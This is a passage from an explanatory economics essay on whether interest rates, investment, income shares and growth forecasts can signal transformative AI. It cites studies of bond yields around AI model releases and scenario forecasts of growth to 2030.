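Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should rise before transformative AI arrives, because investors have reason to think about growth long before it happens. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, while those who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for afterwards. In both cases lenders would demand a higher return.

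The textbook version is

real interest rate = ρ + γ × expected growth in consumption + annual risk of extinction

where ρ measures impatience and γ measures how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If investors were certain that growth would be 30% during the last ten of the next thirty years, the average rate over those thirty years would be about 12%.

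Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so the data contain fewer independent observations than the charts appear to show. Chow and colleagues also found a link between expected growth and real rates in surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. They consider share prices a worse signal because faster growth raises future profits but also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. A risk of extinction lowers share prices further.

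In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong.

A third possibility is that investors take transformative AI seriously but think it improbable. In the example above, a 10% chance of ten years of 30% growth would raise the 30-year rate only from 3% to 3.3%, while a 50% chance would raise it to about 5.1%. The first rise is so small because a bond's price is an average over possible futures, and a safe payment is worth most in the future where growth stays low. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not expect a transformation, but they do little to show that investors have ruled one out.

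### Could good news about AI lower interest rates?

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing, so its effect on interest rates isn't obvious. A more specific objection is that the people who gain from AI may not be the people who set the price of safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a Caleb Maresca paper that models households with different circumstances. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero.

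Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

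In the standard model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome. Taken literally, the 30 releases together would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 1.5 percentage points. That would be most of normal growth, and Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations:

- AI's gains may go to owners of shares, while the households that hold safe bonds expect to lose income.
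- The gains may go to rich households that save most of what they receive, which increases demand for bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The cost of insuring against a US default changed little, however, which counts against this explanation.

Their data cannot show which of these explanations is right. But if good news about AI lowers yields, then low or falling yields are not evidence that investors doubt AI will be transformative.

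Rising interest rates are just as hard to interpret. Most estimates of the US natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and some economists credit expectations of AI-driven growth. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that four market-based estimates fell during three-day windows around AI releases, each by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and news about monetary policy explained none of it. The Transformation Tracker counts elevated real rates as mild evidence of transformation, but the current elevated rates could well be a false alarm.

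Investment gives a more optimistic signal than bonds. Andrews and Farboodi report that Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer high expected growth, with large uncertainty, from technology companies' spending on AI and from industry forecasts. The two results are compatible if the companies building data centres are more confident than buyers of government bonds, or if the gains from AI go mostly to the companies' owners.

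### False alarms and misses

Every indicator can rise without a transformation, and most could stay flat during one. Capital's share of income could stay flat throughout an acceleration. In the automation example, machines are free, so their owners earn nothing and workers receive all income, even when machines do 90% of the tasks and growth is 20%. Real machines are not free, but their share of income could stay small if their prices fell fast enough.

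Energy use has a similar weakness. By Nordhaus's rough calculation, the energy needed for a given amount of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers.

| Indicator | A false alarm | A miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | A rebound from a recession | Growth is still 4% when machines do half of all tasks |
| Capital's share of income | Higher rents or monopoly profits | Machines do much of the work but are too cheap to earn much |
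| Information capital's share of all capital | A computer investment boom like the one that ended in 2000 | Equipment prices fall so fast that the share stays flat while the quantity soars |
| Capital's supply-chain share | Profit margins jump in one industry | A few expensive human tasks hold the share down until just before machines take them over |
| Electricity generation | Drivers switch to electric cars | AI becomes much more energy-efficient |
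| Long-term real interest rates | Heavy government borrowing | Investors think a transformation improbable, or rich households save their gains |
| Spending on AI | Investors overestimate demand | Better algorithms, rather than more hardware, produce the advance |

### How soon could growth reach 10%?

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30% or more within a decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for repeated doublings of the economy in the 2030s. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, take Douglas to mean growth of 100% a year. They think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They accept that AI's abilities are improving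 explosively, but expect long and variable lags before output responds.

One recommendation is to think about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Converting growth rates to levels is a useful check on careless forecasts, but the fact that a hundredfold rise sounds absurd is not evidence about what AI can do.

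Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

- Firms automate work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on goods that need human labour or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the economy's value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

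The second condition is the bottleneck from the automation example. As machines make some goods almost free, spending shifts to goods and services that still need human labour, and growth depends on how fast the range of those goods and services shrinks.

Moll and Imas are probably right that sustained growth above 10% would need most of these conditions, but a short burst might need fewer. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out three scenarios for the United States up to the start of 2030, without assigning them probabilities. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic.

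| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

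Growth reaches 15% in the extreme scenario even though AI affects only office and professional work and faster research adds less than 1% to productivity. So a year of double-digit growth would require extraordinarily fast adoption, but the first and last of Moll and Imas's conditions would not have to be fully met. Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that people used AI for about 1.4% of tasks in mid-2026, and the extreme scenario raises this to 30% in three and a half years. Steam and electricity took decades to spread. However, the model leaves out robotics and some of the ways AI could speed up its own development, which could raise growth.

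Economists who expect AI to eventually automate most work disagree about the pace. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth rises to 13% by 2040 in Charles Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, based on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

Moll and Imas have bet that growth in US GDP per head will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is a much weaker claim than the one in their essay, and they could win it even if growth reached 12% in 2033 and proved the essay wrong.

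Data up to 2026 cannot distinguish between the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios, because they all start from the same point in mid-2026 and almost all the divergence comes after 2027. Both the modest and the extreme scenario imply muted effects so far. If GDP growth fluctuates by about 2 points a year, a test on output from mid-2026 to the start of 2030 would have about an 11% chance of detecting the modest scenario and a 70% chance of detecting the substantial one. It would almost certainly detect the extreme one, but most of the evidence would arrive in the last two years, when the transformation was already under way.
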